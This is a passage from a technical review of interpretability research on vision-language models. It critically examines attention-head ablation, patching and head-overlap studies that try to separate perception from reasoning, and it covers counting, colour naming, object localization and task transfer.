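| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

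The main result is a single dissociation, shown in the first two columns of numbers. Removing the heads chosen by question changed 68% to 96% of memory answers but only 0.8% to 7.5% of image answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory instead.

Memory answers were also much more fragile. Before the researchers discarded any images, the models gave the remembered colour for only 17.7% to 55.7% of the recoloured objects when asked for the usual colour. Even when they did, their preference for that colour may have been small, so modest damage could have changed the answer back to the colour in the image. Lietzow and colleagues don't report the effect of removing random heads. Their closest comparison is removing a set of heads that oppose the patched answer. This changed 0.5% to 19.2% of memory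 answers, but that set was smaller in every model.

The selection method also made it hard to find heads for image answers. A head that reads the strawberry's colour the same way under both questions has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

The heads chosen by image show the opposite pattern in three models, with more harm to image answers than to memory answers. Together with the main result, this has the form of a double dissociation in the Qwen and LLaVA models. But the effect on image answers is small in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in both PaliGemma models the harm to memory answers is greater. The two sets also overlap, with 61% of the heads identified by changing the image also identified by changing the question. Lietzow and colleagues treat the experiment as a check on their main result rather than as a double dissociation.

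Removing heads as a group was essential in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing any single tested head changed at most 9.4% of memory answers, and 85.5% of the answers that changed under group removal stayed the same when heads were removed one at a time. In PaliGemma-3B, removing one head changed 58.7% of memory answers.

The 21 heads chosen by question in Qwen2.5-VL-7B include at least five of the twenty critical counting heads that Che and colleagues found in the same model, if both papers number heads the same way. These five are L19H23, L22H13 and the three leading counting heads, all in layer 26. Choosing heads at random, with the same number in each layer, would give an overlap of about 1.5 heads on average. Because the three heads in layer 26 share keys and values, the overlap is somewhat weaker evidence than five independent matches would be.

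All five also reappeared when Lietzow and colleagues repeated their search on images from WHOOPS!, a set of pictures that defy common sense. One shows a snowplow clearing sand, so the competing answers are "snow" and "sand". The leading counting heads therefore probably help produce many kinds of answers, not just numbers. If so, their presence on the lists for both counting and mathematics would be weak evidence of shared reasoning. The best test would be to remove these five heads and measure performance on counting, colour naming and several unrelated tasks.

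Neither the original images nor WHOOPS! directly compares perception with reasoning. To say what colour a strawberry usually is, a model must recall a fact and ignore the image, but it doesn't have to count or calculate.

### Training on one task and testing the others

Fine-tuning offers a test that doesn't require choosing any heads. In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one task at a time and tested them on 13 tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. The tasks include counting, judging relative depth, solving jigsaws and recognizing artistic styles. The researchers repeated each experiment with four random seeds.

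They measure transfer from task $i$ to task $j$ as the share of the remaining errors that training removes:

$$\mu_{i\to j} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } j \text{ after training} - \text{accuracy before}}{100 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

Accuracy is in percent, and a negative value means that training on $i$ made the model worse at $j$. Like normalized faithfulness, this measure becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Losing one point of accuracy gives −0.02 if the model starts at 50%, but −0.5 if it starts at 98%.

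In the largest model, the tasks form two groups. Nine of them, including counting, relative depth, jigsaws and artistic style, all improve one another. The other four all make one another worse: spotting fake images, reasoning across several views, locating objects, and semantic correspondence (matching equivalent points on different objects). In the smaller models, the largest such groups contain only three or four tasks.

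Similar tasks can also have very different effects. Training on semantic correspondence gave more positive transfer than the average task at all three model sizes, while training on functional correspondence (matching points that serve the same purpose) did more harm than average in the 3B and 7B models. Perceptual tasks therefore don't all improve or deteriorate together.

All 13 tasks and their training data use multiple-choice questions, so some positive transfer may come from learning to answer in that format. Testing the trained models with open-ended questions would help separate this effect from transfer of the skills themselves. BLINK classes counting as perception and contains no purely mathematical task, so the results don't test Che and colleagues' proposal that counting practice improves mathematical reasoning.

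Sachdeva and colleagues also tested the 3B and 7B models on questions about videos. Training the 3B model to count objects in images gave a transfer of 0.14 to counting in videos, but −0.09 to recalling the order in which objects appeared. In the 7B model, training on relative depth helped video counting slightly more (0.07) than training on counting did (0.05), though a difference that small could easily be noise.

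No study of vision-language models appears to have compared a transfer map like this with the overlap between tasks' critical heads. The closest evidence comes from text models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compares heads selected by attention with heads selected by their effect on accuracy. For translations that depend on gender, overlap was high among heads selected by attention but much lower among those selected by effect on accuracy. The paper argues that selecting by effect on accuracy better explains earlier training results, which showed little transfer within most types of translation problem and none between types.

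*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) makes a similar comparison for arithmetic. It trains small models on related tasks, such as addition and subtraction, and tests whether the ability to handle longer inputs transfers from one to the other. At several points in training, it ablates each of a model's 36 heads and compares the resulting drops in accuracy on the two tasks, to check whether transfer improves as the tasks come to rely on the same heads.

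A visual version of this test would need to allow for harm as well as benefit, because training on one task might change shared heads in ways that damage the other. Jaccard similarity is never negative and is the same in both directions, so it can't predict which task will help or harm the other, but it might still predict the size of the effect. With BLINK's 13 tasks, researchers could compare the head overlap for each of the 78 pairs with transfer in each direction, after accounting for similarities in images and question format.

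## Evidence from layers and from written reasoning

If perception and reasoning are separate inside a model, the separation should also appear in evidence other than lists of critical heads. A model has to perceive something before it can reason about it, so perception might happen in earlier layers and, in models that write out their reasoning, earlier in the text. Researchers have looked for both patterns, but mostly haven't compared them with lists of heads.

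### Swapping image tokens and skipping layers

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, tried to find which of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's backbone handle vision and which handle reasoning. They wanted to know this before studying what reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers, changes in the model.

To find where the model processes visual information, researchers made pairs of images that differ in one respect. They ran the model on one image and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors at the image positions with those from the other image. They then measured how often this changed the answer.

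| Task | The two images | What counts as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an object | A photograph of it and a blank canvas | The model answers that it is absent |
| Reading | Two different words on plain backgrounds | The model reports different text |
| Counting | Scenes with different numbers of one kind of object | The model gives a different number |
| Locating an object | The same object in two places | The model's box fits the other place |

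Recognition depended mainly on the first third of the layers (0 to 9), while the other three tasks also needed the middle third (10 to 18). For reasoning, Li and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured errors on text-only mathematics, from school word problems to competition questions. Skipping layers in the last third (19 to 27) increased errors the most. They conclude that vision comes early and reasoning late, and consider the vision pattern consistent with *Bring Reason to Vision* (2025), which studied perception and reasoning by merging models.

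This order is plausible, but the experiments support it less than they seem to. As the paper describes the swap, the new vectors stay in place for all later layers, so swapping at the first layer amounts to showing the model the other image, which is bound to change most answers. The deepest layer at which a swap still works is more informative, because it shows when the information needed for the answer has reached later positions. For counting, this depth fits the patching results of Che and colleagues, where the effect shifted to the last prompt token between about layers 15 and 22.

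Skipping a layer tests whether the model needs that layer's computation. Li and colleagues skipped layers only on text problems, so their results don't show whether late layers matter less for recognizing an object. They also report a limit of 128 tokens per response. Solutions to competition problems often run longer, so the model may have failed many of them even with no layers skipped.

Counting also looks visual in the swap test, although 16 of the 20 critical counting heads are in layers 19 to 26, if both papers number layers from zero. These results don't really conflict, because a swap at the image positions can't detect what heads do with a count after it has moved to other positions. Any task tested this way will therefore look visual.

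### Training some layers and freezing others

Li and colleagues also trained the model with RL while freezing one third of the layers at a time, and used three scores. The vision score counts questions the model answers correctly with the image but not with a black image. The alignment score counts questions it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it. The reasoning score comes from text-only problems.

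| Layers trained with RL | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| All | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| All except 0 to 9 | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| All except 10 to 18 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| All except 19 to 27 | 30 | 27 | 34 |

The reasoning score is 34 with or without the late layers frozen, although the paper's text reports a pronounced drop. If reasoning depended mainly on these layers, freezing them should have prevented most of the improvement in reasoning. Freezing the middle layers gave the highest reasoning score and the lowest vision score. Every score is a whole percentage, which would fit samples of about 100 questions. With samples of that size, the standard error of each score would be nearly 5 points, and most of these differences could be noise.

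Results from hybrid models are similar. Li and colleagues combined layers from models before and after RL, using three published training recipes. Taking the middle and late layers from the RL model raised reasoning scores by an average of 2.7 points and alignment scores by 4.0. Taking the early and middle layers from the RL model instead raised them by 2.3 and 4.7. Hybrids with late layers from before RL therefore did about as well as those with late layers from after it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that RL improves reasoning mainly in the mid-to-late layers.

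### A border that moves with the task

Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, tested where the border between perception and reasoning should go. They wanted to reduce false answers by amplifying the heads responsible for each function. With $v$ for the share of a head's attention that goes to the image and $l$ for its layer, their rule is

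$$\text{perception head: } l \le l_{\text{perc}},\; v \ge \tau_{\text{perc}}; \qquad \text{reasoning head: } l \ge l_{\text{reas}},\; v \le \tau_{\text{reas}}$$

For Ocean-R1, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two attention thresholds are 0.22 and 0.01. The method multiplies the outputs of perception heads by 1.16 and those of reasoning heads by 1.30, and leaves the other heads unchanged.

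Because this rule uses depth to define perception heads, its results can't show that those heads come early. A sweep over more than 150 combinations of the two borders is more informative. The best and worst settings differed by 27.4%. On SEED-Bench, a set of general visual questions, accuracy was highest when perception ended at layers 5 to 9 and reasoning began at layers 2 to 5. On MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with figures, the best results came when reasoning began at about layer 10, though starting it at around layer 24 also worked well.

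Accuracy was generally low when the borders were set between layers 10 and 17. Lu and colleagues suggest that perception and reasoning are intertwined in these layers. The range nearly matches the middle third in the study by Li and colleagues, but that study divided the model into three equal parts, so the match means little. The sweep also changes how many heads the method amplifies. Moving the start of reasoning from layer 10 to layer 17 removes every text-focused head in between from the amplified set. Testing whether the middle layers are special would require amplifying the same number of heads at each depth.

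The borders chosen for Ocean-R1 overlap, with perception ending at layer 7 and reasoning starting at layer 3. The paper's text allows overlap, but its formula requires perception to end no later than reasoning begins. With these borders, almost every layer can contain reasoning heads.

Amplifying each group separately is a better test of the labels. If they are right, amplifying perception heads should help more with visual questions, and amplifying reasoning heads should help more with mathematics. The table shows changes in accuracy on MathVision and on HallusionBench, which tests whether visual illusions and prior knowledge mislead a model.

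| Model | MathVision, perception heads | MathVision, reasoning heads | HallusionBench, perception heads | HallusionBench, reasoning heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | +2.30 | +6.60 | +1.02 | +0.56 |
| Ocean-R1 | +5.96 | +4.30 | −1.26 | +4.96 |
| R1-Onevision | +0.36 | −3.91 | +2.40 | +1.16 |

Only Kimi-VL shows the expected pattern on both benchmarks, and its difference on HallusionBench is half a point. Ocean-R1 shows the reverse. In R1-Onevision, amplifying both groups of heads together raised the MathVision score by 5.58 points, although amplifying the reasoning heads alone lowered it. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that errors arise from the interaction between perception and reasoning. The result could also mean that depth and attention don't identify the right heads.

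Their review of 200 wrong answers points to another gap in the two-stage account. They attribute roughly 16% of the errors to perception, 20% to reasoning and 10% to both, which leaves more than half unexplained even if these groups don't overlap.

Both studies are consistent with the backbone using image information from its early layers onwards and completing some computations much later. But the boundary between perception and reasoning depends on the task and the method, and the evidence doesn't support placing it at any particular layer.

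### When a model writes before it answers

For a one-word answer, the backbone processes the prompt once, so later layers also run later. This no longer holds when a model writes thousands of words before answering. Each new token requires another pass through all the layers, so the early layers for one token run after the late layers for the previous one. The model can therefore reach a conclusion and then attend to the image again.

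Li and colleagues found signs of this in models trained with RL. The models' reasoning tokens attended more to the image than before RL, mainly in the middle and late layers. Training therefore increased attention to the image in the layers associated with reasoning.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily mean looking in the right place. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* tested seven models on 1,450 questions about text in photographs, using prompts that asked for a direct answer, for step-by-step reasoning, or for attention to the relevant region. It measured

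$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{average attention per relevant image token}}{\text{average attention per image token}}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the image scores 1. The average score was lowest with the reasoning prompt, higher with the direct prompt and highest with the region prompt. Higher scores were associated with correct answers, and direct answers were more accurate than reasoned ones. For most of the wrong answers the researchers examined, the written description was largely correct.

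The study took these measurements at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They show that a request to reason disperses attention at the start, but not whether attention disperses further as the reasoning continues. The researchers also redirected selected heads towards relevant regions while the model wrote its response. This raised overall benchmark scores by 1 to 6 points, which suggests that attention to the right region helps the model answer correctly.

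### Localization heads in a reasoning model

Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, measured attention inside the written reasoning of Qwen3.5-4B, which wrote an average of 4,678 tokens per question. Eight of the model's 32 layers use ordinary attention. The researchers examined only the 128 heads in those layers, because the other layers compress the context into a fixed-size state.

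They ranked these heads by how strongly each attended to the region containing the evidence, compared with other regions of equal area, using 96 separate questions and ignoring whether the model answered correctly. A ranking from a different dataset shared six of the top eight heads. They then set the outputs of the top four heads to zero while the model answered 1,396 questions about small details in high-resolution images. As a control, they did the same with four random heads from the same layers.

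| Benchmark | No heads removed | Four random heads removed | Four localization heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 84.8% | 83.2% | 69.1% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 84.0% | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| TreeBench | 49.6% | 49.6% | 40.5% |
| All questions | 74.1% | 73.5% | 60.3% |

Removing the localization heads lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than removing random ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 15.5. The effect also appeared in a separate test on 95 questions, where the model had to choose an option without reasoning first. Removing eight heads selected for that test lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 36.8%, while removing random heads from matching layers made no difference.

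This is good evidence that the model needs these heads for questions about visual detail. It doesn't show that they are purely perceptual, because Wang and colleagues don't report how removing them affects performance on text-only mathematics. If that performance also fell by 13 points, the heads would seem to have a more general role.

Their depth also doesn't fit a simple division into early perception and late reasoning. The top four are in layers 15, 19 and 23 of 32. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model that answers directly, the five strongest are in layers 24 to 27 of 36. Picking out the relevant object seems as perceptual as any task in this area, but none of these heads would count as perception heads under the rule Lu and colleagues used for Ocean-R1, which has its cutoff at layer 7.

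### Looking at the image in the middle of an argument

Wang and colleagues then measured how much the heads attended to the relevant object at different points in the response, compared with a background area of equal size. A score of 0.50 means no preference. On training questions, the score at tokens stating visual facts was 0.77 in the first half of the reasoning and 0.72 in the second, while the score at the token that gave the final answer was 0.50.

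On benchmark questions, the heads' preference for the evidence fell from 0.71 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.61 in the last tenth. At the answer it was 0.59, so the heads still favoured the evidence slightly. A model that writes "the kite is blue" halfway through can later get the colour from its own text.

The decline doesn't by itself explain wrong answers, since it was the same in correct and incorrect responses. Increasing the four heads' total attention to the image enough to offset the growing amount of text barely changed accuracy, which went from 74.1% to 74.2%.

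Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with an extra objective that rewarded ten heads for attending to an object when the reasoning included a fact about it. After the same RL stage, this version was 1.8 points more accurate (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.9) than one trained without that objective, and it used 20% fewer tokens. This result links attention during the reasoning to accuracy more directly than the measurements do.

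### One list of heads for many steps

Most overlap studies score heads by their effect on a single answer token. If a model has already written "there are three triangles", that score may mainly identify heads that copy "three" from the text. It could miss the heads that detected the triangles, even though the written count depended on them.

The measured overlap can then take almost any value, depending on which step researchers score. Suppose counting and colour naming each use ten heads to find objects, ten to work out the answer and ten to copy it to the end. Suppose also that the tasks share all the finding and copying heads, but none of the heads that work out the answer.

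| Part of the response that researchers score | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| The final answer token | 1.00 |
| Every step together | 0.50 |
| Only the steps that work out the answer | 0.00 |

All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If a study reported only the first, readers would conclude that the tasks use the same heads, or that they share nothing if it reported only the last.

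A better comparison would use a separate list of heads for each kind of step within each task. To find these heads, researchers could give the model the beginning of its own reasoning, stop just before it states a fact, and patch heads between matched images. For counting, the text might stop at "the number of triangles is". It would have to stop before the number first appears, because afterwards the model could copy the number from the text whatever the image contained. The labelled steps in Jiang and colleagues' work approximate this, but another model wrote them, so they may not match how the tested model solves the problem.

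Some heads may regulate the reasoning without doing any of its steps. *Does Reasoning Improve Seeing?* examined InternVL and Qwen3-VL models that can either answer directly or reason first. It reports heads in lower layers that control response length, and heads in higher layers related to reasoning and difficulty. Strengthening or weakening the length heads changed how much the model wrote, with little loss of accuracy. Adjusting the reasoning heads in the same way shifted the balance between perception and reasoning, and improved accuracy by up to 5.3%.

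Like the universal heads that Golovanevsky and colleagues found, heads that control length could raise the overlap between unrelated tasks. They also make it harder to separate perception from reasoning by layer, because they sit in low layers but aren't necessarily perceptual.

### The case against two stages

The strongest objection to dividing a model into perception and reasoning is that good visual reasoning might not have two stages. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Position*, subtitled "Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision". They argue that current models encode an image once and don't start reasoning until they generate language. By then, details that are hard to put into words, such as whether two lines cross, may no longer be available, in which case longer reasoning can't recover them.

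Their formal argument limits the error in the answer by

$$\|\hat y - y\| \le L(\varepsilon_{\text{enc}} + \varepsilon_{\text{proj}})$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction and $y$ the correct answer. The encoding gap $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$ is what the vision encoder fails to capture, and the projection gap $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ is what the connector loses. The constant $L$ measures how strongly errors in the visual representation affect the answer. Gao and colleagues claim that the connector brings images with the same content but different geometry close together, so the projection gap can't be zero.

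That step isn't enough to support the claim, because bringing vectors closer together doesn't necessarily destroy information. Dividing every number by 1,000 would bring the vectors for all images closer together, but a later layer could multiply the numbers back. For later reasoning to be unable to distinguish different images, the connector has to give them the same vectors, or vectors too similar to tell apart. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the connector reduces every 5,120 numbers to 3,584, so some loss is possible, but these sizes don't show how much occurs or whether it affects information about geometry.

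The experimental evidence comes from the Turing Eye Test, a set of 490 images that Gao and colleagues made to be easy for people to check but hard to describe. The images include words formed from small scenes, distorted characters, coloured dots like those in tests for colour blindness, and fused Chinese characters. The best average score among fifteen models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, was 0.2% with one attempt per image and 0.4% with 32.

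To find the source of the failures, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt.

| Part trained | Words made of scenes | Distorted characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language backbone | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Connector | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Vision encoder | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Whole model | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

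These results are strong evidence that the encoder was the problem, but they give less support to the argument against two stages. Training the encoder alone left the connector and backbone unchanged, and the model still perceived first and reasoned afterwards. Since it then succeeded on most images, the connector must have been able to pass on the necessary details once the encoder supplied them in a usable form.

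A defender of modularity could therefore reply that perception is a separate component, and that improving it is enough to fix perceptual failures. Gao and colleagues partly accept a version of this reply, that better vision encoders suffice. They object that the gains didn't carry over to held-out tasks with different visual styles, and that even with a better encoder, reasoning still starts only after encoding. The lack of transfer is a real limitation, but it doesn't show that the order of perception and reasoning is to blame, because models often generalize poorly after training on narrow data.

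The tasks are also a poor test of when reasoning should happen, because they mostly require the model to recognize characters, and little is left to reason about after that. A better test would require the model to mentally rotate or connect shapes it can already identify. If it recognized the shapes but failed at the operation even with an excellent encoder, the case for reasoning within perception would be much stronger.

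Other visual details do reach the backbone. Wang and colleagues removed image tokens after encoding and tested Qwen3.5-4B on 524 questions. With only the tokens from the relevant region, it answered 60.7% correctly, compared with 60.1% for the full image and 38.0% for the same number of tokens from elsewhere. This result is compatible with the argument of Gao and colleagues, who limit their claim to tasks that need fine spatial detail and expect nameable objects to survive encoding better than geometry. They also accept that attention to image tokens lets a model retrieve visual information during reasoning, but point out that the encoding stays fixed. The localization heads fit this description, since their attention to the image shifts as the text develops but can't make the encoder process the image again.

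The fine-tuning experiment suggests a check for studies of heads. Before comparing the critical heads for two tasks, researchers could train only the vision encoder on each task and measure how much accuracy improves. A large improvement would mean that many of the original errors began in the encoder rather than in the heads being compared.

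## What overlap can and cannot show about independence

Two tasks can use mostly different attention heads without being independent. The clearest example so far involves recognizing an object and locating it, two tasks that most researchers would call perceptual. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) report that these tasks use largely distinct heads in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, but that removing the recognition heads badly damages localization.

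### Taking an object out of the picture

Their matched inputs are photographs with and without one object. An image-editing model removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Models sometimes report an object just because it fits the scene, so the researchers kept a pair only if all three models they tested recognized the object in the original and none reported it in the edited version. That left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images. They used 50 of these images to score the heads.

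For each head, they ran the model on the edited image and copied in the head's activations from the original, at the positions of the prompt. They measured how well the model then predicted the correct answer, using perplexity. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of the correct answer, and higher values mean that it found that answer less likely. The score, called the mediation fraction, is

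$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{src}}}$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the perplexity on the edited image, $P_{\text{src}}$ on the original, and $P_{\text{patched}}$ on the edited image with one head copied in. If removing the object raises the perplexity from 3 to 9, and patching a head lowers it to 6, the mediation fraction is 0.5. This is the restoring score from activation patching with perplexity in place of the logit difference. The choice of measure affects the numbers. In the example, the head closes half of the gap in perplexity but only 37% of the gap in log-probability.

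For localization, the model had to give the coordinates of a box, while for recognition it had to answer a question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Heads that write numbers would therefore count only towards localization, which lowers the overlap. The image pairs could raise it. Removing an object changes both whether it is there and where it is, so a head that only signals the object's presence could score well on both tasks. Using pairs in which the object moves would isolate location.

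The yes-or-no question also makes the recognition scores less reliable. Across the edited images, the models wrongly answered yes 56% to 70% of the time. When a model answers yes for both images in a pair, the two perplexities can be almost equal, and dividing by their tiny difference can turn a trivial effect into a large mediation fraction. Any difference between the paired runs must still have a causal source, which is why Schaumlöffel and colleagues consider the false answers harmless, but this doesn't stabilize the ratio.

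### Largely distinct, yet far from random

Nearly all heads had mediation fractions close to zero. The exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL. The tasks shared two of their ten highest-scoring heads in LLaVA and one in InternVL. They shared between 15 and 20 of their top 50.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this overlap limited, and most of the heads on each list are missing from the other. But two random sets of 50 heads would share only about two.

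| Model | Heads in backbone | Shared in top 50 | Jaccard similarity | Shared by chance, all heads | Shared by chance, busiest layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 20 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1,600 | 15 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 1,152 | 18 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

The tasks share eight to ten times as many heads as expected by chance when chance is calculated over the whole backbone. The last column uses a much stricter baseline, which assumes that all 50 heads for both tasks come from the busiest layers. The observed overlap is still about one and a half times that baseline. Under this assumption, random sets would share at least this many heads about 1% of the time in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL, and 6% of the time in LLaVA-1.5-13B. A fair chance level probably lies between the two columns, since some important heads are outside these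 layers, especially for recognition.

The top-ten lists are too short to add much evidence. One shared head out of ten would occur by chance about 8% of the time in InternVL. Fifty images is also a small sample, and without two lists for the same task, each made from a different set of images, we can't tell how much of the difference between the tasks is noise.

### When one task feeds another

To test whether the models need these heads, Schaumlöffel and colleagues set heads' outputs to zero in order of mediation fraction and measured localization accuracy. Removing localization heads lowered accuracy a lot, while removing the same number of low-scoring heads had little effect. Removing recognition heads also caused a large drop. They conclude that the model first identifies an object and then locates it.

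The recognition and localization lists overlap too much for this test to be conclusive. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the top 50 recognition heads also removes 20 of the top 50 localization heads, which alone might explain the damage. The low-scoring heads are also a weak control because most of them are in other layers. A better test would remove only the 30 recognition heads that aren't on the localization list and compare the result with removing 30 random heads from the same layers.

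Other results fit the proposed sequence. When the researchers shuffled all image tokens before they entered the backbone, localization in LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, while recognition rose from 58.1% to 62.4%. A model can therefore recognize an object it cannot locate. If recognition comes first, localization without recognition should be very hard to produce. Damage to the heads that write "yes" might ruin recognition and spare localization, but damage to the identification step should ruin both. The researchers measured only how removing heads affected localization, so this prediction remains untested.

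### Separate heads, dependent tasks

Tasks with separate heads can also depend on each other without forming a sequence. They might share a part that isn't a head, such as the vision encoder or an MLP, or a head that doesn't appear on one task's list because that task has a backup for it.

| Hidden link | Causal diagram | Experiment that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Task A feeds task B | image → heads A → heads B → answer B | Remove heads A, then restore the normal outputs of heads B. If B recovers, the damage had passed through heads B. |
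| Both use a part that isn't a head | heads A ← shared part → heads B | Corrupt the shared part and test both tasks. |
| Only task A has a backup | head P or head Q → answer A; head P → answer B | Remove P and Q separately, then together, and test both tasks. |

Two tasks can both depend heavily on the same image tokens, which no list of heads includes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object, about 8% of the image tokens, with an average image vector. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced localization from 35.3% to 5.9% and recognition from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered either score by at most 1.5 points. Studies of heads can just as easily miss MLPs that both tasks use.

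InternVL provides an example of a backup. It processes a small version of the whole image alongside close-up sections, so an object usually appears in both. The researchers replaced the object's tokens in one view or both:

| Object's tokens replaced in | Change in localization | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Close-up sections | −9.7 | −6.6 |
| Whole image | −36.4 | −9.5 |
| Both | −61.4 | −50.1 |

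Removing only the whole-image view hurts localization but barely affects recognition. Recognition loses 50 points when both views are removed, so it relies on whichever view remains when only one is removed. Testing the whole-image view alone would miss this dependence. Self-repair can hide the importance of attention heads in the same way.

### Shared heads, different skills

High overlap is ambiguous too. Counting and mathematics could do entirely separate work and meet only when the model writes a number:

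```
count the objects ──┐
                    ├──→ shared heads ──→ number word
solve the problem ──┘
```

Besides changing the answer vocabulary, researchers could test this by making the count an intermediate step. Suppose the model has to count the triangles in an image and add two. With three triangles, the answer is five. Researchers could take the shared heads' outputs from a run where the model only counts, with six triangles, and insert them into this run. If the answer changes to eight, the heads carry a count that the model then adds two to. If it changes to six, they produce the final number. If it stays at five, the heads don't determine the answer by themselves, and other components may be supplying the number.

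A shared head could also do different work for each task, with one direction in its output carrying colour and another carrying number:

```
              ┌── direction 1 ──→ colour word
shared head ──┤
              └── direction 2 ──→ number word
```

If a counting task and a colour task both rely on one attention head, removing the head would harm both and so suggest a shared skill. To check, researchers could find the direction in which the head's output varies with the number of objects, erase only that direction, and test both tasks, then do the same for colour. If each erasure harmed only its own task, the head would be serving two separate functions. If either erasure harmed both tasks, the tasks would share more than the head itself.

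### Different from reasoning, but not necessarily perceptual

Che and colleagues infer that colour naming relies on pure perception because it shares few critical heads with other tasks, including the reasoning-heavy ones. But recognition and localization also share few critical heads with each other, and both are perceptual. If sharing few heads with a reasoning task made a task perceptual, then sharing few heads with a perceptual task should make it a reasoning task, and recognition and localization would both count as reasoning.

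A task can also differ from mathematics because it needs another kind of reasoning:

```
mathematics ─────→ heads A
spatial puzzle ──→ heads B
colour naming ───→ heads C
```

No two of these tasks share any heads, not even the two reasoning tasks, so calling colour naming perceptual requires positive evidence beyond the lack of overlap. Under the narrow definition, a perceptual task is to report an attribute of one object, so the model shouldn't have to combine information from several places after the encoder has finished.

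Researchers could test whether colour naming requires less combination of visual information than counting by using attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens. Schaumlöffel and colleagues used it to stop later tokens from attending to an object. It could also leave only a direct route to the last prompt token, which would still have access to the question and to the tokens of the relevant objects, while the image tokens could no longer exchange information in the backbone. If the model could still name colours but could no longer count, colour naming would require less combination. This result would apply only to the backbone, since the encoder could have combined information earlier.

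### Two programs for counting?

The distinction between separate heads and separate skills matters for *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, which trained a tiny vision-language model to count letters in text up to 99 and black stones on Go boards up to 49. The model counted letters perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy on stones fell to zero from 50 onwards.

The researchers masked attention heads one after another, starting from the top layer, and looked for the smallest set that preserved the model's accuracy. The sets for visual and textual counting didn't overlap in 73.58% of cases. The paper concludes that the model effectively runs two subprograms, with no shared counting circuit.

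The percentage counts examples, not heads. In about 4,709 of 6,400 test examples, the two sets had no heads in common, and in the rest they had at least one. The language part of this model has two layers with two heads each, so there are only four heads to choose from. How often two random sets would have nothing in common depends on their size:

| Heads in the two sets | No overlap by chance |
|---|---|
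| One and one | 75% |
| One and two | 50% |
| Two and two | 17% |

If the sets usually contain one head each, random selection would produce the same 73.58%. If they usually contain two, that figure would suggest real separation. Even then, all the examples come from one trained model, so they amount to far fewer than 6,400 independent tests. Retraining the model from several random starting points would provide more independent evidence. It would also help to compare visual examples with each other, because if two images of stones often have disjoint sets too, a lack of overlap between stones and letters would be weak evidence of separation.

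Another result in the paper makes complete separation less likely. After training on comparisons, the model could judge whether an image contained as many stones as a string contained letters. It was more than 70% accurate for 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would give 50%, although it couldn't name any of those quantities. To match 75 stones with 75 letters, a model has to put both quantities in a form it can compare.

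The counting failure might also have a simpler explanation. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and when it fails, it tends to answer 49, give a small number such as 5 or 6, or give no answer. No board in training had more than 49 stones, so whenever the answer for an image began with 5, that digit was the whole answer. If the fives come mainly from boards with 50 to 59 stones, the model gets the tens digit right but stops too soon, which could happen with or without a shared counting circuit.

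Researchers could test directly whether the visual and textual counting heads use the same format for numbers. Given an image of 20 stones, they could replace the visual heads' output at the last position with the textual heads' output for 30 letters. If the answer became 30, the format would be shared. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar when they exchanged sections of image and text circuits in larger models.

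The researchers who trained the Go-stone model also studied Qwen3-VL-32B, comparing its errors instead of its attention heads. When the model counts from images, its errors vary widely in size, but when it counts from text, it is often off by exactly one. They take this as a sign of two unconnected mechanisms. But a single counting mechanism could produce the same pattern if it received less usable information from images than from text.

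### An older argument about brain damage

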